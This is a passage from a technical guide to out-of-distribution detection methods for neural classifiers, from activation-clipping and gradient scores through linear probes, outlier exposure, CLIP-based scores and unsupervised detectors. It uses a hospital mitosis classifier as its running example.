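ReAct puts a ceiling $c$ on every feature:

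$$h'_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

A common choice of $c$ is the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data. The method assumes that OOD inputs get their high logits from a few abnormally large activations, so that clipping lowers their logits more than those of ID inputs.

ASH keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its usual variant, ASH-S, then multiplies the survivors by $e^{r}$, where

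$$r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{top}} h_j}$$

and "top" means the activations that ASH keeps. SCALE computes the same factor but applies it to all the activations and removes none.

Suppose one input has features $(4,3,2,1)$ and another has $(9,1,0,0)$. ReAct with a ceiling of 3 changes them to $(3,3,2,1)$ and $(3,1,0,0)$, so the first loses 10% of its total activation and the second loses 60%. If ASH keeps the top half, $r$ is 10/7 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the multipliers are 4.17 and 2.72. ASH turns the first vector into about $(16.7, 12.5, 0, 0)$, and SCALE turns it into about $(16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2)$. Under all three methods, the input whose activation is spread over more features looks more ordinary, provided the winning class depends on those features.

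ReAct, ASH and SCALE add little computation. ReAct needs activations from ID data to set its ceiling. ASH and SCALE can compute their scaling factor from the input itself, but someone must choose what share of the activations counts as "top". In their comparison, Krumpl and colleagues tuned such settings on a validation set that included OOD images.

These methods depend on a particular pattern of activations, and they fail badly when a network does not have it. Müller and Hein ran ASH on their 44 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 of 91%, compared with the 95% that random scores would give. ReAct's FPR95 was above 99% on three models from the ResNet family but 42% on a fourth that had a different training objective. The pattern can change with the training recipe as well as the design of the network. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024)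 scales the logits directly to reduce this dependence. For the hospital, a good published result for ReAct or ASH is weak evidence unless it comes from a network very similar to its own.

### Gradient scores

ODIN uses the gradient with respect to the input. GradNorm, the only detector that Krumpl and colleagues class as gradient-based, uses the gradient with respect to the weights. It asks how strongly the weights would have to change to make the output uniform over all the classes, and assumes that this pull is stronger for ID inputs. For the final layer, the size of the gradient reduces to a simple product, which needs no backward pass:

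$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = -\Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor in the GradNorm score is the total activation, and the second measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform. An input with large features and a confident prediction therefore scores as in-distribution, and GradNorm fails on OOD inputs that produce both. Plain Mahalanobis distance tends to score large feature vectors as OOD, so the two methods can disagree sharply on the same image.

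### Requirements and typical failures

The costs below are in addition to the classifier's normal prediction.

| Score | Information read | Fitting data | Cost per input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax probabilities | None | Negligible | Accepts an OOD input that resembles one class; flags ID inputs between classes |
| MaxLogit | Largest logit | None | Negligible | Accepts an OOD input with strong evidence for a class; flags faint ID inputs |
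| Energy | All logits | None | Negligible | As for MaxLogit; also accepts OOD inputs that resemble several classes |
| ODIN | Softmax probabilities at high temperature; input gradient | OOD examples for tuning, in the original procedure | One more forward pass and one backward pass | New classes similar to the known ones |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Labelled training features | Distance to each class mean | Near OOD; inputs with short feature vectors |
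| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | Labelled training features | As above, plus one background distance | Inputs that are strange only in ways unrelated to class |
| Mahalanobis++ | Direction of the feature vector | Labelled training features | Distance to each class mean | Inputs that are strange only in feature length |
| k-nearest neighbours | Direction of the feature vector | Training features; no labels | Search of the stored features | Flags rare ID types; accepts OOD inputs that land among training features |
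| ViM | Features and logits | Training features; no labels | One projection | OOD inputs inside the principal space with high logits |
| ReAct | Logits after clipping the features | ID activations to set the ceiling | Final layer again | Networks in which OOD inputs cause no activation spikes |
| ASH and SCALE | Logits after rescaling the features | None for the factor; validation data for the percentile | Sorting, then final layer again | Networks with a different activation pattern |
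| GradNorm | Total activation and softmax probabilities | None | Negligible | Confident OOD inputs with large activations |

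## Checking whether the model's features can separate new inputs

All the scores described so far use features or logits from a network trained to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that this makes them unsuitable for OOD detection. A distance in feature space measures how unusual an input's features are, and a logit score measures the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

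The network's features may not contain the information that any score would need to detect OOD inputs, in which case trying one score after another would waste time. An operator with some OOD examples can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's frozen features.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on three classes of small photographs: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of its test images correctly. They also tested it on dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

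To see how far this problem extends, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets: new classes from ImageNet-OOD, photographs of textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out images. Even with OOD examples to learn from, the oracle made errors on the harder sets. Larger models reduced these errors only slowly. With features from a very large version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on internet-scale image data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear rule might separate some inputs that a linear one cannot.

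Detectors also do worse than the oracle because they have no information about which features distinguish OOD inputs. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and OOD inputs differ only in the first, where their mean is two standard deviations higher. A probe that learns to use that feature has an AUROC of 0.92. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 100 features, 99 of which are noise, and its AUROC is only about 0.58. Using only the first feature to compute the distance would raise the AUROC to 0.86.

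Li and colleagues measured this effect by applying principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together. Keeping whichever number of components between 32 and 256 gave the best result raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. An operator could not do this without OOD data. The best directions also depended on the OOD set. With one of the networks, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM use only ID data to discount some directions, and they brought little or no improvement on the more accurate networks.

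Logits are computed from the features, so they cannot separate inputs whose features coincide. Ambiguous ID images cause false alarms with logit scores, as they do with MSP. Logit scores distinguished between ImageNet photographs containing objects from several classes and ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave OOD pictures of stripes confidence scores as high as those for ID images.

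### How well the scores work anyway

The mismatch that Li and colleagues describe is real, but it often makes little difference to detection, and detectors get good results on many benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested four image classifiers on 18 far-OOD pairs, and the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on every pair. In separate tests on images, text and scanned documents, Balachandran compared a linear probe with the best of three detectors. The probe's advantage was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD tests. It reached 0.29 in the hardest test, where the OOD class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

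Some of this success may not depend on what the network learned. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, the detectors still responded strongly to changes in appearance.

The standard benchmarks are also unusually favourable to these methods because their training images are so varied. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that the same methods do worse when all the training data come from one domain, as in medical imaging or industrial inspection. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on colon tissue and found that MSP had an FPR95 of 38% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like tissue. They argue that because every training image shows tissue, this fact never helps to predict the label, so training discards it. They prove this for an idealised network that keeps only what the labels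 require, but real networks keep more. On the same classifier, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 28% on the digits and only 3% on small photographs of everyday objects. The mitosis classifier is also trained on a single domain, so results on varied photographs are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on it.

Another reply is that these scores help catch the model's errors, even if they don't identify OOD inputs. This supports using MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed for both purposes, but not the later scores, which don't beat MSP at finding errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) confirmed this in a large comparison covering many sources of error, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced score consistently beat MSP across medical datasets. An operator who only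 wants to catch errors therefore has little reason to use a more complex score.

### A test on materials

The largest study to compare detectors with probes, *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), comes from materials science. It used graph neural networks that predict a physical property of a crystal from its atoms and the connections between them. These networks output a single number rather than class logits, so a detector has to use their features.

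Yu and colleagues combined five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials, such as oxides against everything else or cubic crystals against other shapes. They used the larger group as ID data and the smaller as OOD, and dropped divisions with fewer than 50 materials in the smaller group. They then ran 15 detectors on each of the 264 remaining combinations. Cosine similarity to the closest training example did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.531, and every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of chance.

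They then trained linear probes to find out why, and sorted the five tasks by two cutoffs:

- A **method bottleneck** means that the probe's mean AUROC is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05. The features contain a usable difference that the detectors miss.
- An **encoder bottleneck** means that the probe's AUROC is below 0.55. The encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, has not kept a difference that the probe can find.
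- A task is **mixed** if the probe reaches 0.55 but its lead over the detectors is smaller than 0.05.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity | Label using the mean | Label using cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method | Mixed |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method | Mixed |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder | Encoder |
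| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder | Encoder |

As the table shows, both method bottlenecks disappear if one compares the probe with the best detector instead of the average of the 15 detectors, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The best detector seems the more sensible comparison, since a user would choose a single detector to deploy.

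Results also vary widely within a task, which the averages don't show. For refractive index and shear modulus, some probes had an AUROC near 1, especially when oxides or halides defined the OOD group. But when Yu and colleagues compared each probe with probes trained on shuffled labels, only 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus did significantly better at the 1% level. Most settings in the two "method" tasks therefore look like encoder bottlenecks, and a bottleneck label is more informative for a single setting than for a whole task.

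The encoder bottlenecks are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus, the resistance to compression, from average bond stiffness and density, without keeping finer details of composition or symmetry. Shear modulus depends on the direction of the bonds, so those details help to predict it. This explanation is plausible, but it would be surprising if a network for bulk modulus kept no linear trace of whether a material contains oxygen. On bulk modulus and formation energy, the mean prediction errors were also nearly the same for ID and OOD materials. A random division of the materials would produce the same pattern of chance-level probes and equal errors, so the result needs an independent check. Some of the OOD groups were also hardly unusual. In several settings, the high-symmetry crystals were closer to the average ID composition than a random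 sample of ID materials was.

Detection was better where the network's predictions got worse. Yu and colleagues plotted each detector's AUROC against the logarithm of the ratio of OOD error to ID error. In the 153 settings where error rose, cosine similarity's AUROC rose by about 0.18 with each doubling of this ratio, and the relationship explained 45% of the variation. This is encouraging because large errors matter most. But the mean AUROC in those settings was only 0.549, and computing the ratio requires correct answers for the OOD materials, so an operator can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. Yu and colleagues also measured how much error one avoids by withholding predictions on the inputs that a detector scores as most unusual. Perfect knowledge of the errors would give the largest improvement over withholding at random, and each detector achieved on average between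 14% and 37% of that improvement.

### A procedure for one's own model

The hospital can run the same comparison on its mitosis classifier in an afternoon or so, once it has the images.

1. **Collect OOD examples of each kind to flag.** The specification lists 200 images each of misfiled cervical cells, folded tissue, pen marks and severe blur. Half of each should stay untouched for the final test. The ID images should come from the calibration set, because a network may treat its own training images differently from new ones.
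2. **Check that the OOD examples are really new to the model.** Balachandran found a benchmark of scanned documents that counted memos as OOD although the classifier had trained on memos. A probe separated them perfectly, while one detector had an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the same detector scored 0.911.
3. **Train a linear probe for each kind, and score it only on held-out images.** With 1,024 features and a few hundred images, a linear boundary can nearly always separate the two groups it was fitted to, even if the labels are random. Cross-validation avoids this trap, provided that all cells from one slide stay in the same fold. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how high an AUROC can arise by luck.
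4. **Run the detector on the same held-out images** and compare the two results, one kind at a time.

The cutoff of 0.55 in *MOOD* is suitable for checking whether the features contain any relevant information, but it is far too low for deciding whether a detector is good enough. Under the hospital's specification, a detector may miss at most 20% of any one kind of new input, with at most 2% false flags. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, meeting those limits requires an AUROC of about 0.98. Measuring the miss rate directly at 2% false flags is better still. In the table below, "good" means the result meets the specification.

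| Probe | Detector | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The score uses the relevant features | Keep the detector and run the final test |
| Good | Poor | Irrelevant features drown out the difference, or the OOD class was in the training data | Rule out the second reason, then change the detector |
| Poor | Poor | The features contain no sufficient linear difference | Try a nonlinear probe, then change the features |
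| Poor | Good | The difference is nonlinear, or the probe had too few examples | Keep the detector and run the final test |

When the probe performs well but the detector performs poorly, you can check for contamination by removing the suspect class from the detector's fitting data and refitting the detector, without retraining the network. Balachandran did this in 20 cases of deliberate contamination, and the best detector's AUROC rose from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00.

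**Changing the detector** can be as simple as adjusting the covariance matrix. Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which the training data vary least, and these are often the wrong ones. In four of Balachandran's tests, 86% to 94% of the average difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance. One can reduce the imbalance by mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

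$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,c\,I$$

Here $c$ is the average variance of the features, and $\gamma$ ranges from 0, which gives the usual distance, to 1, which gives the plain Euclidean distance. Raising $\gamma$ improved AUROC in most of Balachandran's tests, by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues found a steady improvement from a similar change on ImageNet-OOD. If the hospital has enough labelled examples of a recurring problem, such as pen marks, it can also deploy the probe to detect that problem, alongside a general score for everything else.

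**Changing the features** can mean using an earlier layer, a different model or a retrained network. Yang, Kar and colleagues used features from a pretrained DINOv2 model without retraining it. Averaged over ten single-domain datasets, a nearest-neighbour score on these features had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on new classes within the domain. They then used this score to filter inputs before applying a nearest-neighbour score to the classifier's own features. With one of their classifiers, adding the filter reduced FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% but left it at 64% on new classes. In the hospital, such a filter could stop a chest X-ray filed as a tumour slide, but it probably wouldn't help with an unfamiliar type of tumour.

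### What a probe cannot show

A probe's result applies to the kinds of OOD input in its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. The hospital could get some idea of this risk by training a probe on three of its four kinds of OOD input and testing it on the fourth.

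A high AUROC may also result from how the images were collected. If all the blurred cells come from slides with one stain batch, the probe may learn to detect the stain instead of the blur. Even without this problem, a detector fitted only on ID data may not match the probe's AUROC, because the probe learned from labels that the detector doesn't have.

A low AUROC from a linear probe also doesn't prove that the features can't separate ID from OOD inputs. If one feature is always −1 or 1 for ID inputs and always 0 for OOD inputs, a linear probe on that feature does no better than chance, while a nearest-neighbour detector separates the groups perfectly. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also training small neural networks as probes, and the results differed from those of the linear probes by only 0.023 on average. Even when a probe on the last layer fails, earlier layers or the input itself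 may still contain the information needed to separate the groups.

A probe can measure whether two groups of inputs differ, but it can't show whether the difference makes the classifier less accurate. When conditions change, such as when cells are slightly blurred, the hospital has to label some of the images and compare the classifier's error rates. It doesn't need this comparison for new classes, because every answer the classifier gives for them is wrong.

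## Retraining, outlier examples and image-text models

If the classifier's features don't separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones, an engineer can retrain the classifier, train several classifiers, or add a second model trained on other data. All of these take more compute than a post-hoc score, and retraining can change the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Outlier exposure

The most direct approach is to train the classifier on examples of things it doesn't know. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collected images that belonged to none of the known classes and added a second term to the usual training loss:

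$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the correct class gets a higher probability. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability on an outlier. With three classes, this term is 3.08 for an outlier with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.10 for one with equal probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the operator computes MSP as before.

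In most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more passes through the data, with a large, varied collection of photographs as outliers. They then tested it on OOD datasets it had not seen. Average AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10, from 0.73 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.67 to 0.91 for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. The comparison was with MSP on the original classifier, so these gains don't show how outlier exposure compares with later scores. The team often used only about 1% of a collection of 80 million images, and using 50,000 images hardly worsened detection.

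The choice of outliers matters more than their number. Training images with added noise did not help, because the network memorised the noise and did not learn to detect other OOD inputs. Detection hardly improved for a CIFAR-100 classifier when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Outliers also help less when they are too easy to distinguish from the training data. In the text experiments, detection was weaker unless the team first processed the outliers to resemble the training text, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial differences.

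Evidence is mixed on whether outlier exposure works when deployed inputs differ from the training outliers. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. But when Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that a network learns little about manufacturing defects from random photographs, and that the method works poorly when anomalies are subtle. Folded tissue seems closer to a manufacturing defect than to an emoji, so the hospital would need outliers from its own slides.

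Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on ordinary images fell, and accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by over 10%. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of inputs can also lower its confidence on unusual examples of a known class. If most of the hospital's pen-mark images came from scanner B, for example, the classifier might learn to give low confidence on everything from that scanner. Adding labelled images from scanner B to the first term of the loss should reduce the risk.

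### Synthetic outliers

An engineer without suitable outliers can generate some. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with a network that generates images near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.90, and adding real photographs then raised it to 0.97.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoid generating images by creating outliers in the feature space. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) works in four steps during training:

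1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, and fit a Gaussian to each class with one shared covariance, as in Mahalanobis distance.
2. Sample vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones. These are the virtual outliers.
3. Pass them through the final layer to get logits, and compute their energy.
4. Add a loss term that trains a small extra network to separate the energies of virtual outliers from those of real training examples.

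VOS needs a training run but no extra images. Du and colleagues tested it mainly on object detectors, which locate and label objects in images. For a detector of everyday objects, AUROC was 0.89 with VOS and 0.84 with an energy score on the ordinary model. On driving scenes the figures were 0.87 and 0.77, but plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.85. Accuracy on the known objects stayed about the same.

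The gain did not appear on a large image classifier. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, applied several methods to the same pretrained network after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Average AUROC was 0.912 with VOS and 0.915 with energy. One likely limitation is that virtual outliers are unusual combinations of features the network already computes, so they add no information about what real OOD inputs look like.

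### Logit normalisation

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) traces overconfidence to the length of the logit vector. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the logits are $(2,1,0)$. Doubling them to $(4,2,0)$ leaves the prediction unchanged but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.87, which lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps lengthening the logits of examples that the network already classifies correctly. The remedy is to divide the logits by their length, and by a temperature $\tau$, before computing the loss:

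$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

The vectors $(2,1,0)$ and $(4,2,0)$ now have the same loss, so the network can't lower its loss by making the logit vector longer. The extra arithmetic is trivial, and most of the computation is in the training run. Dividing by the length never changes which logit is largest, but training with a different loss produces different weights, so the network's accuracy has to be measured again.

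*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) presents a version for models that are already trained. It subtracts the mean logit before dividing by the length of the logit vector, so it works even when a vendor supplies only probabilities. The paper proposes the method for catching the model's own errors, and it may not detect new classes.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The operator averages their class probabilities and flags an input when the average is spread over many classes. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, if three networks each give 98% to a different one of three classes, each network is confident, but the average is one third for each class.

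Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, found that first computing each network's MSP and then averaging the scores was consistently the worst option they tried, because it ignores disagreement between the networks. In the example above, it would give a confidence of 98%.

Three networks take three times as much compute to train and run as one. On photographs of 23 kinds of texture, moving from one small network to three raised accuracy from 79.5% to 81.0% and AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83. When about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% and AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. These gains are modest for three times the compute, though both predictions and detection improve.

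Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks measures uncertainty about which network is right, which shrinks with more ID data even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. They showed this with a related method, a probabilistic final layer, which got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew.

### Comparing images with words

The image-text model CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image and its description get vectors pointing in similar directions. To classify a photograph, an engineer writes a prompt such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the prompt whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This requires class names but no further training images.

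CLIP changes what "out-of-distribution" means. Its training data probably included many images of foxes, so a fox is OOD only if the operator left "fox" off the list of classes. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, say that models like CLIP have blurred the boundaries between OOD detection and its neighbouring tasks.

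#### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies MSP to the similarities. If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class $i$, then

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

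Skipping the softmax often improves detection with an ordinary classifier but worsens it with CLIP. CLIP's similarities lie close together, typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one, so a temperature of 1 has the same effect as ODIN's very high temperature. The score then depends on how far the best match is above the average. On ImageNet, using the largest similarity without a softmax raised average FPR95 from 43% to 69%.

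Ming and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. On that classifier, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.82 and energy had 0.92, compared with 0.91 for MCM. An operator with labelled training data would therefore have done slightly better with energy, a post-hoc score, than with MCM. The trained classifier was also more accurate, at 84% for the larger CLIP model compared with 73% from class names alone.

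#### NegLabel

MCM uses only the names of known classes. NegLabel, from Jiang and colleagues, adds a pool of $M$ other names, called negative labels, and measures what share of the image's total similarity falls on the known ones:

$$\text{share}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{c_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{c}_j/\tau}}, \qquad s_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = 1 - \text{share}(x)$$

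Here $\tilde{c}_j$ is the similarity to the $j$-th negative label, and $\tau$ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Because the numerator sums over all the known classes, an image that could be either a husky or a malamute does not look out-of-distribution if both are known.

Suppose the known classes are "dog" and "cat". The table gives made-up similarities for two photographs, and the resulting shares when the pool contains only "violin" and "tractor" and when it also contains "fox".

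| Photograph | Dog | Cat | Violin | Tractor | Fox | Share without "fox" | Share with "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 | Over 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Fox | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 | Over 0.999 | 0.020 |

Without "fox" in the pool, the fox looks almost exactly as ordinary as the dog. Adding that one word is enough to expose it.

Jiang and colleagues drew their pool from WordNet, a large lexical database, and kept the 10,000 nouns and adjectives least similar to the names of the known classes. Choosing the words takes a few minutes, and scoring an image then takes about a millisecond. On ImageNet, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 0.94 and an FPR95 of 25%. With randomly chosen words, FPR95 was 35%. AUROC was lower with either 1,000 words (0.92) or 50,000 (0.93).

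Choosing words far from the known classes works well for far OOD but tends to leave out the close relatives needed to detect near OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image-text models on near-OOD photographs. Mean FPR95 was 78% with the best score that used only the known class names, 75% with WordNet words added, 59% with close relatives of each class suggested by a language model, and 14% with the true names of the OOD classes.

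*NegRefine* (2025) points out another risk, which is that a negative label may be a subcategory of a known class. If "dog" is a known class and "spaniel" is in the pool of negative labels, an ordinary spaniel may look OOD. *TINS* (2026) selects words by comparing them with sample images of each known class, so it helps only operators who have such images.

### Comparisons outside familiar photographs

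Most of these results come from photographs of everyday objects, which CLIP handles best. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested textures and satellite images. Their method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities of three models: a network trained on the task, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, and CLIP with class names. The table shows AUROC for near and far OOD, with the same CLIP model throughout.

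| Known classes | MCM, near / far | NegLabel, near / far | COOkeD, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| Textures | 0.62 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.98 |
| Satellite images | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.99 |

NegLabel did better than MCM on ImageNet but worse on near OOD in the other three rows. Training on the task's own images helped most on textures and satellite images, and most of that benefit required few trained parameters. On textures, the linear classifier on CLIP's features had an AUROC of 0.89 by itself, higher than the ensemble of three small networks, with about 0.5 million trained parameters instead of 35 million.

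COOkeD did not always beat a good post-hoc score. On ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the post-hoc score SCALE had higher AUROCs than COOkeD on both near OOD (0.81) and far OOD (0.97), but COOkeD classified images more accurately (80% against 76%).

Class names are a poor starting point for the mitosis classifier. "Neither a mitotic figure nor a lookalike" is hard to write as an image description, and Wisell and Sekeh found that scores based on class names ranked some tissue images worse than guessing would. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained image model doesn't need class names.

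### When retraining is worth it

The hospital should first try deploying a probe or giving the detector features from a second, pretrained model. Both take less work than retraining and leave the classifier's answers unchanged, so nobody has to validate those answers again.

Retraining makes sense if both attempts fail, the same kinds of OOD input recur, and the hospital has real examples of them. It also makes sense if the department was going to retrain anyway, since adding outliers then takes little extra work. Either way, the engineer has to refit any feature-based detector and reset its threshold, because its statistics came from the old network. The engineer should then test on a kind of outlier left out of training, and measure accuracy on ordinary images and on images from scanner B.

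A small loss of accuracy can cancel a large gain in detection when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images at a hospital are OOD, and retraining cuts the share that the detector misses from 40% to 10%. The detector then catches three more OOD images per 1,000, but if accuracy on the other 990 falls by one percentage point, the classifier makes about ten more mistakes. The hospital is better off keeping the old classifier unless a missed OOD image does over three times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

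## Detectors that learn what normal data look like

The detectors in this section learn from examples of normal data and need no class labels. Unlike most of the detectors described so far, they don't need a trained classifier, so an operator can use them with only a table of past payments or sensor readings, most of them normal. They can also take image pixels or features from a pretrained network as input, so the hospital could use them too.

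### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

The simplest method applies the nearest-neighbour score from earlier, the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, to any kind of input instead of classifier features. Its main hyperparameters are $k$, the distance measure and the scaling of the columns. If one column holds income in dollars and another holds age in years, income determines almost every distance unless the engineer rescales both.

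Plain distance uses the same scale across the whole dataset, although some regions may be much denser than others. Suppose the training values are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 7 and 9, and $k=1$. A new point at 2.0 is 0.8 from its nearest neighbour, while the training point 7 is 2 from its own. Plain distance therefore ranks 7 as more anomalous, even though 2.0 is eight times as far from the cluster near 1 as the points in that cluster are from their nearest neighbours.

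Local outlier factor (LOF) compares each point's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

1. For each training point $b$, find $d_k(b)$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Define the reachability distance from $a$ to $b$ as $\max(d_k(b),\, d(a,b))$. The maximum stops tiny distances inside a cluster from distorting the result.
3. Compute the local density of $a$ as one over its average reachability distance to its $k$ neighbours, $N_k(a)$.
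4. Divide the neighbours' average density by that of $a$:

$$\text{LOF}(a) = \frac{1}{|N_k(a)|}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \frac{\text{density}(b)}{\text{density}(a)}$$

The new point at 2.0 has a reachability distance of 0.8 to its neighbour at 1.2, so its density is $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The neighbour's density is $1/0.1 = 10$, so the new point's LOF is $10/1.25 = 8$. The point 7 has two equally close neighbours, 5 and 9. All three have a density of $1/2$, so the LOF of 7 is 1, which is normal.

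LOF gives the better answer if the cluster holds readings from an idling machine, which hardly vary, and the other values come from the same machine under load. But it can raise false alarms near a dense cluster. A new point at 1.5 gets a LOF of 3, though it is only 0.3 from the cluster. LOF can also miss inputs next to a sparse region. A new point at 11 gets a LOF of 1, although it lies outside the range of the training data. The right cutoff also varies between datasets, because density is much more uneven in some normal data than in others.

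### Isolation forest and ECOD

Isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data, often 256 rows.
2. Pick a column at random and cut it at a random value between its minimum and maximum.
3. Keep cutting each part in the same way until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Repeat for a hundred or more trees, pass the new input through each, and average the number of cuts on its path.

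If $\bar{h}(x)$ is that average and $c(m)$ is the average expected for a subsample of $m$ rows, the score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(m)}$$

For 256 rows, $c(m)$ is about 10.2. An input that takes 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76. With the six values from before, the first cut has a 25% chance of isolating the point 9 and about a 1% chance of isolating the point 1.0. The main hyperparameters are the subsample size and the number of trees. The columns don't need rescaling.

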